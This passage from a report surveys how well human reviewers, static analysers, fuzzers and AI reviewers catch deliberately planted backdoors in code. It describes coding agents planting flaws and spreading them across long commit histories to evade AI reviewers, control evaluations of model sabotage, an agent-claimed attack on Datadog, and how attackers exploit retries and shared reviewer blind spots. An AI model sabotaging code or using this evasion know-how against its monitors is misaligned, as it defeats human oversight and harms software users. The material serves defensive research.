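The programs in the experiments were small, but so is a typical pull request. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request in April 2026 changed 61 lines, fewer than the changes in either experiment by Braz and colleagues. The surrounding code is a more important difference between the experiments and real review. The experimental changes contained everything a reviewer needed to find the flaw, whereas the company had about 6.5 million lines of code in more than 1,000 repositories. A line that looks harmless in a pull request can be dangerous because of something in a file that the reviewer never opens.

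Working reviewers know their own project, can ask the author questions, and have more at stake than the volunteers in an online experiment. The experiments by Braz and colleagues deliberately used code that no participant knew, so an experienced maintainer might notice more than their participants did. Knowing a project helps less when AI has recently written most of it, and the developer who submits an agent's change may not be able to explain it.

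Reviewers' expectations probably matter more than size or familiarity. Students in the Hack-a-Vote course knew they were looking for sabotage, and the Pvote reviewers also knew which 100 lines to read. Someone who reviews dozens of changes a month may never encounter a deliberate payload. Telling reviewers to look for security problems worked well in the 2022 experiment, but each volunteer reviewed only one change, so the experiment couldn't show whether the instruction would still work after a hundred harmless ones.

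In the 2022 experiment, uninstructed volunteers caught one flaw 3% of the time and the other 21% of the time. If reviewers did the same, and 68% of changes got a human review, as at the company, they would catch roughly 2% to 14% of such flaws. Volunteers told to look for security problems caught the two flaws 46% and 61% of the time, which would raise the range to roughly 31% to 41%. These figures combine one company's review rate with results from volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code, so they are not a forecast for any real team. They also describe flaws that nobody had disguised.

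Even if the uninstructed reviewers read every change instead of 68% of them, they would catch only 3% to 21%. In this example, getting reviewers to think about security would help more than having them read every change, even if they still read only 68%.

All the flaws planted in these experiments affected what a program did when it ran. A competent reviewer who checks only whether the code is correct and secure could still approve a message encoded in test data. Text addressed to a later AI session is readable, but the reviewer would have to consider how a coding agent might interpret it, and ordinary security review doesn't train people to do that.

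## How much do static analysis and other automatic checks catch?

A program can examine every line of every pull request, including changes a rushed reviewer might skip, so many projects run tests, compiler warnings and static analysis before merging. These checks mostly look for accidental bugs, so they work best on payloads that resemble such bugs.

### How the checks work

The simplest static analysers match patterns. A rule might list functions that copy text without checking whether the text fits in the memory set aside for it. The analyser splits the code into names and symbols, searches for those functions and reports every line that uses one. Flawfinder, a free tool by the same Wheeler who studied underhanded code, works roughly like this. Semgrep, another widely used tool, also matches the structure of the code, so a rule can still work after somebody changes the spacing or renames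 a variable.

A compiler can warn about code that is legal but probably wrong. In the C language, one equals sign stores a value and two compare values. The Linux backdoor of 2003 had one equals sign where a reader would expect two. With the right setting, the widely used compiler gcc warns about a single equals sign in a condition unless the programmer adds an extra pair of parentheses to show that it is intentional. A saboteur could add the parentheses too, but Wheeler points out that they show reviewers where to look carefully.

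Data-flow analysis follows information through a program. Suppose the recipe website puts a visitor's search text into a database query. The analyser has a list of sources, where untrusted data enters, and a list of sinks, where such data could do harm. The search box is a source, and the function that runs the query is a sink. The analyser marks the visitor's text as untrusted and follows it through every variable and function that receives it. If the text reaches the query without passing through a function that makes it safe, the analyser reports a possible SQL injection.

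The result depends heavily on the lists. If the site's own function for making text safe is missing from them, the analyser will give false warnings, and if its function for running queries is missing, the analyser will give no warning. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that gaps like these hampered both traditional and AI-based analysers, and that precise descriptions of a project's own functions substantially improved detection.

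### A backdoor can be valid code

None of these methods requires information about what the program is for, so they work on almost any project, but they can also miss a backdoor entirely. The login page described earlier, which opens the owner's account to anyone who types one particular name, compares the name with a fixed piece of text and then grants access. Its code makes no memory error, uses no dangerous function and sends nothing untrusted to the database. The owner might have requested the exception so that a support company could log in. The code would be the same either way, so analysing it alone can't show whether the owner wanted the exception.

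A stricter rule could flag every comparison between a user's input and fixed text, but many programs have good reasons to make such comparisons. The tool Stringer does something similar, listing the fixed strings in a program that are most likely to be part of a backdoor's trigger. In tests reported in *ROSA*, Stringer found only 4 of 17 backdoors, and an analyst would have had to inspect an average of 308 strings per program.

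People can find the distinction hard too. Earlier research had described a fixed username and password in the software of a Trendnet device. *ROSA* considered adding them to its collection of backdoors, but concluded after manual analysis that they were a harmless workaround for users who had left their login details empty.

A tool can do better if somebody writes down what the program should do. HumIDIFy, another tool that *ROSA* discusses, identifies what kind of server a program is and compares its behaviour with a profile written by experts. The profile might allow a web server to read and write files but forbid it to use a certain network protocol, so the tool would flag a web server that used that protocol. However, it would not detect a secret password, because web servers are supposed to accept passwords. A team could write a more specific rule, such as a list of the only functions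 allowed to grant an owner's access, but they would have to think of it and keep it up to date. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets a precise statement of its intended behaviour, takes this idea much further.

The saboteur therefore faces a trade-off. Disguising a payload as a bug makes it easier to deny, but ordinary bug-finding tools may catch it. Writing it as an explicit exception in valid code avoids those tools, but a reviewer who reads the line and knows the project may ask why it is there.

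### Underhanded-code contests

Programming contests are a rare public source of code written to deceive a reader. The earliest one Wheeler found was Daniel Horn's Obfuscated V Contest of 2004, in which contestants wrote short programs that appeared to count votes correctly but did not. That contest inspired the Underhanded C Contest, which ran from 2005 to 2009 and again from 2013 to 2015. Later contests covered cryptography, JavaScript and Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains.

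The contests have helped defenders. Many entries in the 2017 Solidity contest gave a new variable the same name as a built-in feature of the language to mislead readers. Solidity's developers had added warnings about such names shortly before the contest, and they used the results to improve the language and its compiler further.

The cryptography contest was less encouraging, because many of its winners exploited highly technical weaknesses in the mathematics or its use. Wheeler concluded that only specialists could review such code properly. General rules about confusing names or misleading layout don't catch code that does exactly what it appears to do but uses a weak method.

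### Wheeler's forty programs

Wheeler's 2020 analysis tested whether simple countermeasures would expose underhanded code. It used the Obfuscated V Contest's published entries, two of which were Wheeler's own.

The first difficulty was understanding the attacks. The contest's website explained how each program cheated, but four of the explanations were wrong, misleading or incomplete. One gave a swapped letter and digit as the cause, when the main fault was in the arithmetic. Another left out the compiler setting that caused the miscount. The wording of a third suggested the wrong function, and a fourth described an attack that was missing from the posted program. Wheeler excluded that program, leaving 40. So even people who knew that a program was malicious, and had a hint about how, could misidentify the cause.

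Wheeler listed 15 countermeasures, ranging from clearer fonts to safer programming languages, and selected five simple ones to compare with the samples. The table shows how many of the 40 programs each would expose, counted from Wheeler's results for each program. Some programs appear in more than one row.

| Countermeasure | Programs exposed |
|---|---|
| Turn on many of gcc's warnings | 15 |
| Restrict macros, which replace one piece of code with another before compilation | 9 |
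| Forbid names that readers can confuse with the digits 0 and 1 | 8 |
| Run the program with a tool that detects memory errors | 5 |
| Colour and reformat code so that comments can't disguise it | 2 |
| At least one of the five | 30 |

The five countermeasures together exposed 75% of the programs. They would have exposed one more if gcc's check for misleading indentation had worked as intended. Wheeler thought six of the other nine would look suspicious to a human reviewer. The last three did not look suspicious, but Wheeler suggested further checks that might catch them.

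Wheeler concluded that a small set of simple countermeasures could significantly reduce the risk. The individual results offer some further support, because the countermeasures caught more than the clumsiest entries. Wheeler thought 25 of the 40 programs would not look suspicious to a reader, and the countermeasures exposed 21 of those. They also exposed seven of the eight programs that the contest's judges had given at least 6 points out of 10.

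Wheeler chose the five countermeasures after studying the attacks, and acknowledged that this could seem unfair. A new set of programs would probably give a lower figure. Wheeler also predicted some of the memory-error tool's results, because there wasn't time to run it on every program. All the samples were malicious, so the analysis provides no false alarm rate. That matters especially for gcc, which also gave many correct warnings about ordinary mistakes in the same programs. Wheeler didn't count these as detections, but a real reviewer would have had to sort through them.

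The samples were also short, old and mostly written in C. Several of the tricks depended on macros or memory errors, which many newer languages don't allow. The contestants were trying to fool human readers and had little reason to avoid a particular set of compiler warnings. A saboteur today could run the project's checks before submitting a change and rewrite anything they flagged. A coding agent can do the same, since running checks is part of its normal work.

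Nine of the programs were latent backdoors, designed to miscount only on election day. The five countermeasures exposed seven of these, but gcc's warnings exposed only two. One of the two that escaped all five was Wheeler's own entry, which ran different counting code on that day. Wheeler commented that static analysis would have trouble with it because it used nothing sophisticated to hide the problem. It had no confusing names or memory errors, and many legitimate programs also behave differently on certain dates.

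Wheeler noted that tests which ran every line of that program would have found the fault easily. If the tests had missed the election-day code, a coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run, would have marked it as untested. But large projects often have many untested lines, and whoever writes a change usually writes its tests too. The other 31 programs gave wrong counts on ordinary days, so good tests would have exposed them without any special countermeasure.

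Wheeler argues that the countermeasures need not be perfect. Underhanded code must do a specific wrong thing and also look right, and each extra check makes it harder to do both. This is a good argument for using checks that are easy to run, since they rule out many simple tricks. But the 75% figure is a poor guide to how often they would catch a payload whose author knew about them.

### How often do analysers flag real vulnerabilities?

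Studies of accidental vulnerabilities use larger and more realistic programs. For *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues collected 815 real commits that contributed to 319 known vulnerabilities in 92 C or C++ projects. They ran five free analysers on the code as it stood at each commit, which is roughly what a project would do during review.

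The researchers could identify a vulnerable function in 697 of the commits. Flawfinder did best of the five tools, giving a warning somewhere in a vulnerable function for 52% of commits. At least one tool did so for 541 commits, or 78%.

The 78% overstates the catch rate, because a warning in a vulnerable function may be about something other than the vulnerability. When Charoenwet and colleagues examined 400 warnings in vulnerable functions by hand, only 7% correctly identified both the vulnerability and the line. Another 17% identified only one of the two, and 76% were irrelevant. A reviewer who investigated every warning might still notice the real flaw, but one who had learned to expect false warnings might not look.

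The warnings were slightly more useful for deciding what to read first. In a simulation, a reviewer had time to read a quarter of the changed code and started with the functions that had warnings. With the most helpful tool, the share of vulnerable functions among those read was about 12% higher than when reading in the normal order. The tools were also quick enough to use during review, with average running times from 20 seconds to 45 minutes.

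Some of the missed flaws looked easy to catch. In one, a program checked security certificates through functions supplied by Windows, while the relevant rules were written to match a different library or particular wording. Charoenwet and colleagues found that a small deviation from the expected pattern could let a flaw escape. A saboteur could deliberately introduce the kind of deviation that programmers in these projects made by accident, because the rules of free analysers are public.

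Other results are even worse. Charoenwet and colleagues cite a study in which seven Java analysers detected and correctly classified only 12.7% of vulnerabilities. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free version of Semgrep on four WordPress add-ons, each with a known vulnerability. Semgrep missed all four vulnerabilities but reported 19 other issues. Four vulnerabilities are too few for a reliable percentage, and the study notes that better rules might have found more.

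Recent studies agree that most warnings are false, although the share varies by tool. Li and colleagues classified 5,896 of 6,442 warnings (92%) from 24 active open-source projects as false. They used an AI agent to label most of the warnings and checked samples by hand. The 92% figure covers both traditional analysers and AI-based tools, some of which did much better. The lowest share of false warnings for any tool was 9% in C and C++ and 32% in Java. In nearly two-thirds of the false warnings, the tool had misclassified a point in the program, for example by treating something harmless as a source or a sink.

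The security company Ghost Security reported a similar figure. According to Help Net Security's *91% noise*, it scanned nearly 3,000 public repositories for three common kinds of vulnerability and found that more than 91% of the warnings were false. It estimates that a person needs about 10 minutes to check each warning. The company's report promotes using AI to sort warnings, so the company has an interest in making the older tools look bad.

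These percentages are the share of warnings that were false, whereas a false alarm rate is the share of harmless changes that were flagged. If an analyser examines 1,000 harmless changes and one vulnerable one, and flags the vulnerable one and 10 of the harmless ones, 91% of its warnings will be false, but its false alarm rate will be only 1% and it would be an excellent tool. The studies don't report how many harmless changes their tools left unflagged, so they show how much work the warnings create but not how well the tools separate harmless changes from vulnerable ones.

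Improta's study of poisoned training data did measure both rates, and static analysis caught just over half of the deliberately insecure examples. But nobody had tried to disguise the insecure code, and an attacker who knew which analyser the defender used could have chosen examples that it missed.

In *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) screened 1,003 developers and found that only 204 used static analysis for security. Of those, 59% used only one tool and 54% did not adjust the tool's settings. The five analysers in Charoenwet and colleagues' study together covered far more commits than any one alone, so a typical team probably gets less protection than the studies suggest.

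### Scanners for malicious packages

Malicious-package scanners look for deliberately harmful code in libraries that strangers publish for other developers to install. They typically check for behaviour that is common in malware but unusual in legitimate libraries, such as an installation script that downloads and runs a program, code that collects passwords, or a long encoded string that the library decodes and executes. Some also compare a package with its earlier versions or check whether its name imitates that of a popular package.

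This approach suits packages whose main purpose is to attack whoever installs them. A library for formatting dates has no obvious reason to read saved passwords, so a scanner can flag one that does. The scanner needs only a very simple implicit specification, that libraries of this kind don't do such things, rather than a detailed statement of what the library should do.

The assumption is less useful for a change inside an application. The recipe website legitimately uses the network, reads passwords and opens customers' accounts, so a payload that did the same wouldn't stand out. A scanner's catch rate on known malicious packages measures how well it recognises packages similar to those already caught, so it can't be applied to underhanded changes in a pull request. In NVIDIA's demonstration, for example, a scanner might have stopped the malicious library that redirected the coding agent,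 but the five-minute delay the agent added to the developer's program contained nothing typical of malware.

### Finding backdoors by running the program

Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of automatically generated inputs. The fuzzer changes inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code, so it gradually explores more of the program. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, but a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one, so an ordinary fuzzer could enter the secret password that opens it and report nothing.

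*ROSA* gets around this problem by comparing similar inputs. It first spends a minute collecting inputs that take different routes through the program. It then matches each new input with the collected input that took the most similar route, and compares the requests that the program made to the operating system in each case. If the requests differ, it reports the new input as suspicious. For example, almost every wrong password leads to an error message. If one wrong password makes the program start running commands instead, *ROSA* will flag it. Nobody has to describe the correct behaviour in advance, because the program's response to similar inputs serves as a rough substitute.

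The researchers tested *ROSA* on 17 programs with backdoors. Seven of the backdoors were authentic, and the other ten came from a colleague who had not worked on the tool. They ran each test ten times, for eight hours each time. *ROSA* found every backdoor at least once and succeeded in 156 of 180 runs, taking an hour and a half on average. It missed one of the router backdoors in every run with the standard starting inputs, but found it in seven of ten runs when the researchers supplied inputs aimed at the part of the program that contained it.

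*ROSA* recognised the backdoor whenever the fuzzer produced the secret input. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer never produced it. An expert would have had to examine about seven reports per program on average, at roughly two minutes each, far less work than examining Stringer's 308 strings. The expert still needed to know how the program was supposed to behave, and the researchers say no fully automatic method can yet replace that judgment. They didn't test clean programs separately, so the results don't include a false alarm rate in the sense used here.

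A determined attacker can evade this method by making a backdoor respond only to messages signed with the attacker's private key. The xz backdoor, the best-known recent one, works this way, so *ROSA* left it out of the test. A fuzzer could not break the cryptography in any reasonable time, so the method would have missed this backdoor.

*ROSA* also needs a payload that responds to the program's input and changes the program's requests to the operating system. The election-day programs would be hard for it to detect, because their trigger was the date and printing a false total can make the same requests as printing a true one. It could not detect a message in a comment, because comments don't run.

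### Scoring projects instead of code

In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to predict where an attacker could most easily hide a backdoor. They started with 319 important packages in the Debian operating system and scored the 66 that had a valid public GitHub repository. The score combines how many important packages depend on the project, how many unreadable files it contains, how strictly its community controls changes, and how safely it configures its automatic builds and tests. A language model helps with the parts that need interpretation, such as whether a pull request's description matches the change.

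About 35% of the projects kept binary files, which people can't read as text, among their tests. The xz attacker hid the payload in such files. Yan and colleagues rated 53% of projects as high-risk for how easily a newcomer could gain a position of trust, and 39% as high-risk for their automatic builds and tests, often because these ran outside components that somebody else could change.

These measurements show how much opportunity a project offers for hiding a backdoor. The framework doesn't search for backdoors, so it has no catch rate, and most of the projects with risky features presumably contain none. Yan and colleagues designed parts of the framework around the xz attack, so a high score for xz was to be expected. They still present xz as a validation because it received the maximum score for binary test files and for the number of important packages that depended on it. They also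 showed that small changes to the weights hardly altered the ranking of projects, which makes the ranking stable but doesn't show that the top-ranked projects are more likely to contain a backdoor. Testing that would require a set of later attacks that weren't used in the design.

A score could still help a team decide which projects deserve an intensive check, such as several days of fuzzing or a specialist review. It is less suited to payloads from a coding agent. Much of the framework measures how hard it is for an outsider to win the trust needed to add code to a project, but a coding agent already has its user's permission to write code.

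## How often do AI reviewers catch planted defects?

An AI reviewer is a language model that judges or repairs a proposed code change, often with tools for reading files and running programs. Unlike most automatic checks, it can consider what a change is supposed to do, and it doesn't get tired. In an October 2026 test with more than a thousand planted flaws, three AI reviewers each caught between 85% and 91%. They did much worse when the flaw was spread over a long series of real changes. The test didn't measure how often they would reject harmless code.

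### Rerunning the exploit

In *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) set AI attackers against AI reviewers in 14 open-source C and C++ libraries. Each attacker was a coding agent with real maintenance work to do. It also had to plant a memory error, which makes a program read or write outside the memory set aside for it. Finally, it had to write a proof of concept, a short program that triggered the error and crashed the library.

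The proof of concept made objective scoring possible. A grading program first ran it on the library without the attack, then with it. The attack counted only if the library crashed in the second run but not the first. A reviewing agent then received the change, without the proof of concept, and had to either approve it or reject and repair it. Finally, the grading program ran the same proof of concept on the code as it stood after review. If the library still crashed, the attack had survived, regardless of what the reviewer wrote in its report.

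This definition of a catch is strict. A reviewer got no credit for repairing the wrong lines, undoing the whole change, breaking the build, or rejecting the change but leaving the flaw in place.

Six models produced 1,088 valid attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 85% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and GPT-6-Sol ran in Codex, so GPT-6-Sol's higher rate may come partly from the surrounding software.

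The instructions told the reviewers that most changes were safe, but also which kind of flaw to look for. Human reviewers catch far more security problems when they know to look for them, and the same may be true of AI reviewers. In control evaluations, a related kind of test, researchers tell a model to sabotage its task while another system tries to detect it.

### Long histories make flaws harder to find

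The attackers worked under three conditions. Some received only a description of one task, such as fixing a reported bug. Others also received the project's own correct fix, so they could closely imitate it. The rest received a series of 50 to 199 real commits by human developers and were told to spread the flaw across at least two of them. In that condition, the reviewer had to examine the whole series.

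The table shows the share of valid attacks that still worked after review.

| What the attacker received | Valid attacks | Survived Sonnet 5 | Survived Opus 4.8 | Survived GPT-6-Sol | Survived all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of one task | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Task and correct repair | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% | 11 |
| Long series of real commits | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% | 17 |
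| All attacks | 1,088 | 14.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% | 28 |

The three AI reviewers missed almost none of the attacks in single tasks but 17–24% of those in long histories. Fewer than 3% of all attacks got past all three.

The rows involve different work, so some of the increase may come from harder tasks. To isolate the effect of the history, Yang, Lee and colleagues had Sonnet 5 review 143 of the long-history attacks twice, once with the full series and once with only the altered commits and any later ones that depended on them. Sonnet 5 caught 90% of the attacks in the short version and 80% in the full one. The final code was identical, so the drop came from the surrounding honest work. This is a good argument for small pull requests, although a reviewer who sees each small change separately could miss a flaw that appears only when several of them combine.

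The catch rate also depended on the attacker. When GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, ran in Claude Code, 37% of its long-history attacks got past review by Sonnet 5, compared with 14–28% for the other models. The average catch rate is therefore an unreliable guide for a team that expects a capable attacker.

The reviewers' ranking also changed with the project. In a smaller test on the JavaScript engines of the Chrome and Firefox browsers, Sonnet 5 caught 93 of 106 valid attacks and GPT-6-Sol caught 85. GPT-6-Sol missed 12 of the 17 attacks in long histories of Chrome's engine.

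### What successful reviewers did

Yang, Lee and colleagues compared what reviewers did when they missed an attack with what they did when they caught one. Each cell in the table shows the percentage for misses first, then for catches.

| Reviewer's behaviour | Sonnet 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed none of the planted lines (long histories only) | 38% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 36% / 0% |
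| Neither compiled nor executed anything | 16% / 2% | 43% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Created no new test inputs | 60% / 27% | 74% / 65% | 52% / 15% |
| Ran the project's existing tests | 27% / 19% | 14% / 7% | 57% / 33% |

In more than a third of their long-history misses, Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Sol never looked at the planted lines. Reviewers also caught more attacks when they ran code. When attackers had the correct repair, Opus 4.8 caught about 70% of attacks in reviews where it ran nothing and 94% where it ran code. Writing new test inputs was most strongly associated with catching an attack. Reviewers ran the project's existing tests more often when they missed the attack, and in most of those misses the tests passed. The attackers were told to keep the library working normally on ordinary input, so a passing test suite was weak evidence of safety.

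These are associations. A reviewer that already suspects a line is more likely to write a test for it, so the suspicion may explain both the test and the catch.

The reviewers also failed in different ways. When a Claude model missed an attack, it left the code unchanged about four times in five, usually because it had approved the change. GPT-6-Sol rejected the change in 79 of its 100 misses but repaired the wrong code. If a project had used GPT-6-Sol as its reviewer and discarded every change it rejected, it would have kept out about 98% of the attacks. But in about nine out of ten of those wrong repairs, GPT-6-Sol never named the planted code in its report. A reviewer that rejects changes for reasons unrelated to the attack may also reject many harmless ones.

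Adding a reviewer from a second vendor looks promising, since GPT-6-Sol caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed. Yang, Lee and colleagues propose this and four other defences: reading every changed line, testing the changed code with the reviewer's own inputs, checking that a copied repair keeps all the original's parts and tests, and verifying every rewritten comment. They haven't tested any of the five as a defence, and a second reviewer would add its own false alarms.

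### Flaws that don't crash a program

CyberDual covers only memory errors in C and C++, and many newer languages largely prevent such errors. It includes no encoded data and no text addressed to a later AI session, neither of which would crash a program. The grader also didn't check whether repaired code still worked as intended, so a reviewer could get credit for deleting a useful feature along with the flaw.

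Studies of accidental flaws suggest that AI reviewers have more trouble finding some other kinds. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed in its own code, many of which involved who was allowed to see or do something. When the models reviewed the pull requests that had introduced 40 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 did best, finding 57% after the researchers improved its instructions. Sonnet 4.6 found the most when the models searched the repository for 49 known flaws, at 69%.

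*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI review on 90 AI-written bug fixes that had all passed a benchmark's tests. By stricter standards, 55 were wrong. At medium effort, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than any of the reviewers in CyberDual, accepted 26 of the 55 wrong fixes and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 6%. At high effort, it still accepted 25 of the wrong fixes. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original bug reports for 32 of the 55 may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked.

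These studies used different models and definitions, so the difference in their detection rates can't be attributed to the type of flaw alone. But a memory error can produce a crash, and a reviewer can look for one without knowing what the project is for. To find a missing access rule, the reviewer must know who should have access. A latent backdoor in valid code, such as a login page that lets in one particular name, is more like a missing access rule than a memory error. The rates in CyberDual may therefore be too high for such backdoors.

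### Backdoors in compiled programs

BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma, tests whether AI agents can find backdoors and measures how often they raise false alarms. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues planted backdoors in several open-source network programs, including a web server (*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, 2026). They gave the agents only the compiled programs, which was also all FireEye's analysts had for SolarWinds' Orion. The agents had tools for reconstructing readable code, and in most tasks they had to say where the backdoor was.

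The best model in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, found 49% of the backdoors, although a skilled human analyst could have spotted them relatively easily. When the program was clean, the models falsely reported a problem 28% of the time.

In one failure, Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor, noticed that it ran a command, and assumed this was a legitimate feature without checking where the command came from. In CyberDual, Sonnet 5 similarly named a planted function but judged it safe in 37 of its 125 approvals of surviving attacks. Making a reviewer read every line wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake.

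A later leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, covers 26 models and 33 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors with a 17% false alarm rate. A version of GPT-5.2 built for coding found 46% with no false alarms, so a reviewer can come close to the best catch rate without raising many false alarms. However, only some of the 33 tasks use clean programs, so the model's true false alarm rate could be several percent. The models date from early 2026 or before, and current ones may do considerably better. Reviewers of pull requests also have the source code, which is much easier to read than code reconstructed from machine code.

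### Datadog's reviewer

Datadog, a company that sells monitoring and security software, runs an AI reviewer called BewAIre on its own pull requests. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues explain in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that it labels each change as benign or malicious and alerts security engineers to those it labels malicious. An early prototype had a false alarm rate above 10%. Over six months the team refined the instructions, collected better examples and excluded patterns known to be safe, which cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week across nearly 10,000 pull requests.

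Lamb and colleagues report a balanced accuracy above 93.5% but no overall catch rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless changes that the reviewer correctly passes. If that share was 99.97%, the catch rate was at least about 87%. This estimate assumes that both figures come from the same data. That is doubtful because wrongly flagging 0.03% of harmless changes means flagging about 1 in 3,300, and the test set contained only hundreds of pull requests.

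The company later added a second stage, which Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger agent investigates the suspicious ones, for example by looking up the author's history. On 690 test changes, this cut false alarms from 17 to 0. Even if all 690 were harmless, the underlying false alarm rate could still be 0.4%, or about 40 false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. The months of everyday use are better evidence that the rate is low, but outsiders can't check them.

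The attacks Datadog describes mostly steal passwords or run disguised commands, and this behaviour stands out more than underhanded code. Nobody knows how many malicious changes BewAIre has missed in real use. Doutre and colleagues themselves call the system "not foolproof". Datadog also has a commercial interest, because it offers malicious pull request detection to customers.

A fast alert doesn't always stop an attack. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe an attack on Datadog's public repositories on 27 February 2026 by an account that claimed to be an AI agent. BewAIre raised an alert about half a minute after the first malicious pull request opened. Eighteen minutes later the attacker opened a second one, and an automatic workflow ran the attacker's command within 15 seconds. BewAIre classified the change correctly, but the workflow ran without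 waiting for the result. The workflow had limited permissions, so the attacker could do little with it.

### When malicious changes are rare

Suppose 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of malicious changes but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million changes, it will catch 90 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be real.

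A better catch rate would hardly help, because even if a reviewer caught every malicious change, only about 1 in 100 of its alarms would be real. The table shows the effect of changing the false alarm rate while the catch rate stays at 90%.

| False alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False alarms per 10,000 changes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | Clean programs in Grabowski and colleagues | 2,800 | 0.03% |
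| 6% | Opus 5.5 in Shen and colleagues | 600 | 0.15% |
| 1% | Invented example | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.03% | Datadog's figure in Lamb and colleagues | 3 | 23% |
| 0.001% | Target in Grabowski and colleagues | 0.1 | 90% |

The second row slightly overstates the problem, because the reviewer in that study was looking for any serious bug, and unintentional bugs need fixing too.

Alarms can be useful even when most are false. With a 1% false alarm rate, an alarm raises the chance that a change is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112. A person or a slower, more expensive AI reviewer could examine about 100 of every 10,000 changes instead of all of them. Datadog's two stages work this way. But the second check has to be good at clearing harmless changes, or the false alarms will pass through it.

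### Ten attempts

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. If a reviewer has an independent 90% chance of catching each of ten attempts, the chance that it catches all of them is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 65%.

Real attempts may not be independent. When Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 repeat 20 reviews at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time. Submitting an identical change ten times may therefore give the attacker little more than the original 10% chance, and a defender may likewise gain little by running the same reviewer again.

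An attacker who learns from each rejection could do better than 65%, because they would avoid repeating whatever gave earlier attempts away. Choosing favourable conditions also helps. If every attempt had the 24% chance of survival that long-history attacks had against Sonnet 5, ten independent attempts would give about a 94% chance of at least one success.

An attacker's odds also depend on what happens after a catch. An attacker who loses access at the first catch has only a 10% chance of getting anything through before then. But if the flaw looks like an honest mistake, the reviewer may fix it and let the author keep submitting code. A coding agent may be especially likely to get more chances, since people expect it to make mistakes and may never compare the flaws from different sessions.

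### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argues that coding agents should replace mandatory human inspection for most changes because they can serve all the usual purposes of review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge within a team, at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a change may wait more than a day for useful feedback. An agent can start immediately, read far more of the project and run the tests.

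Monperrus also thinks that having people review agent-written code is a dead end, because they can't keep up with the volume. They approve code that looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of security. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

The studies of overloaded and uninstructed human reviewers support this criticism, but the evidence that agents are ready to take over is weaker. Monperrus reports no new experiment and relies partly on a benchmark in which agents repair bugs that have already been reported, whereas a reviewer has to find unreported ones. Opus 5.5 reviewed fixes that Shen and colleagues took from that benchmark's family of tasks, and it accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

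Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether projects could manage with little or no human supervision in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 review tasks from public projects, each based on a real bug. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on private company code, where they more often needed knowledge of the wider project.

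The best agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging. Yang, He and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved, because each agent missed at least a fifth of these bugs. But the best agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that human review had missed and people discovered only after merging, which supports Monperrus's position. People and agents therefore seem to miss partly different bugs, which is a reason to use both.

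*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from lower scores. The best agents it tested, which used older models, detected only about a third of known defects, and the paper recommends that agents assist human reviewers rather than decide alone what to merge.

### Shared blind spots

Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may silently approve code it doesn't understand, be manipulated by text inside a malicious change, or overlook a flaw that the same model wrote. The paper's main remedy for missed defects is to have several independent agents review each change and require them to agree. This works well only if the agents make different mistakes. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of flaws will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones.

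In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that models with similar training tend to miss the same flaws. Without a separate statement of what the code should do, a reviewer can only check the code against itself. Zietsman tested this by planting bugs in small functions. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, but results were much less consistent for five bugs that broke industry-specific rules. All four AI reviewers in that test missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all five attempts. Only Gemini caught a violation of an aviation fuel rule, and it did so every time, so using a different vendor helped in one case and not the other. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument and calls the results directional, so they show that models can miss the same bugs, but not how often this happens.

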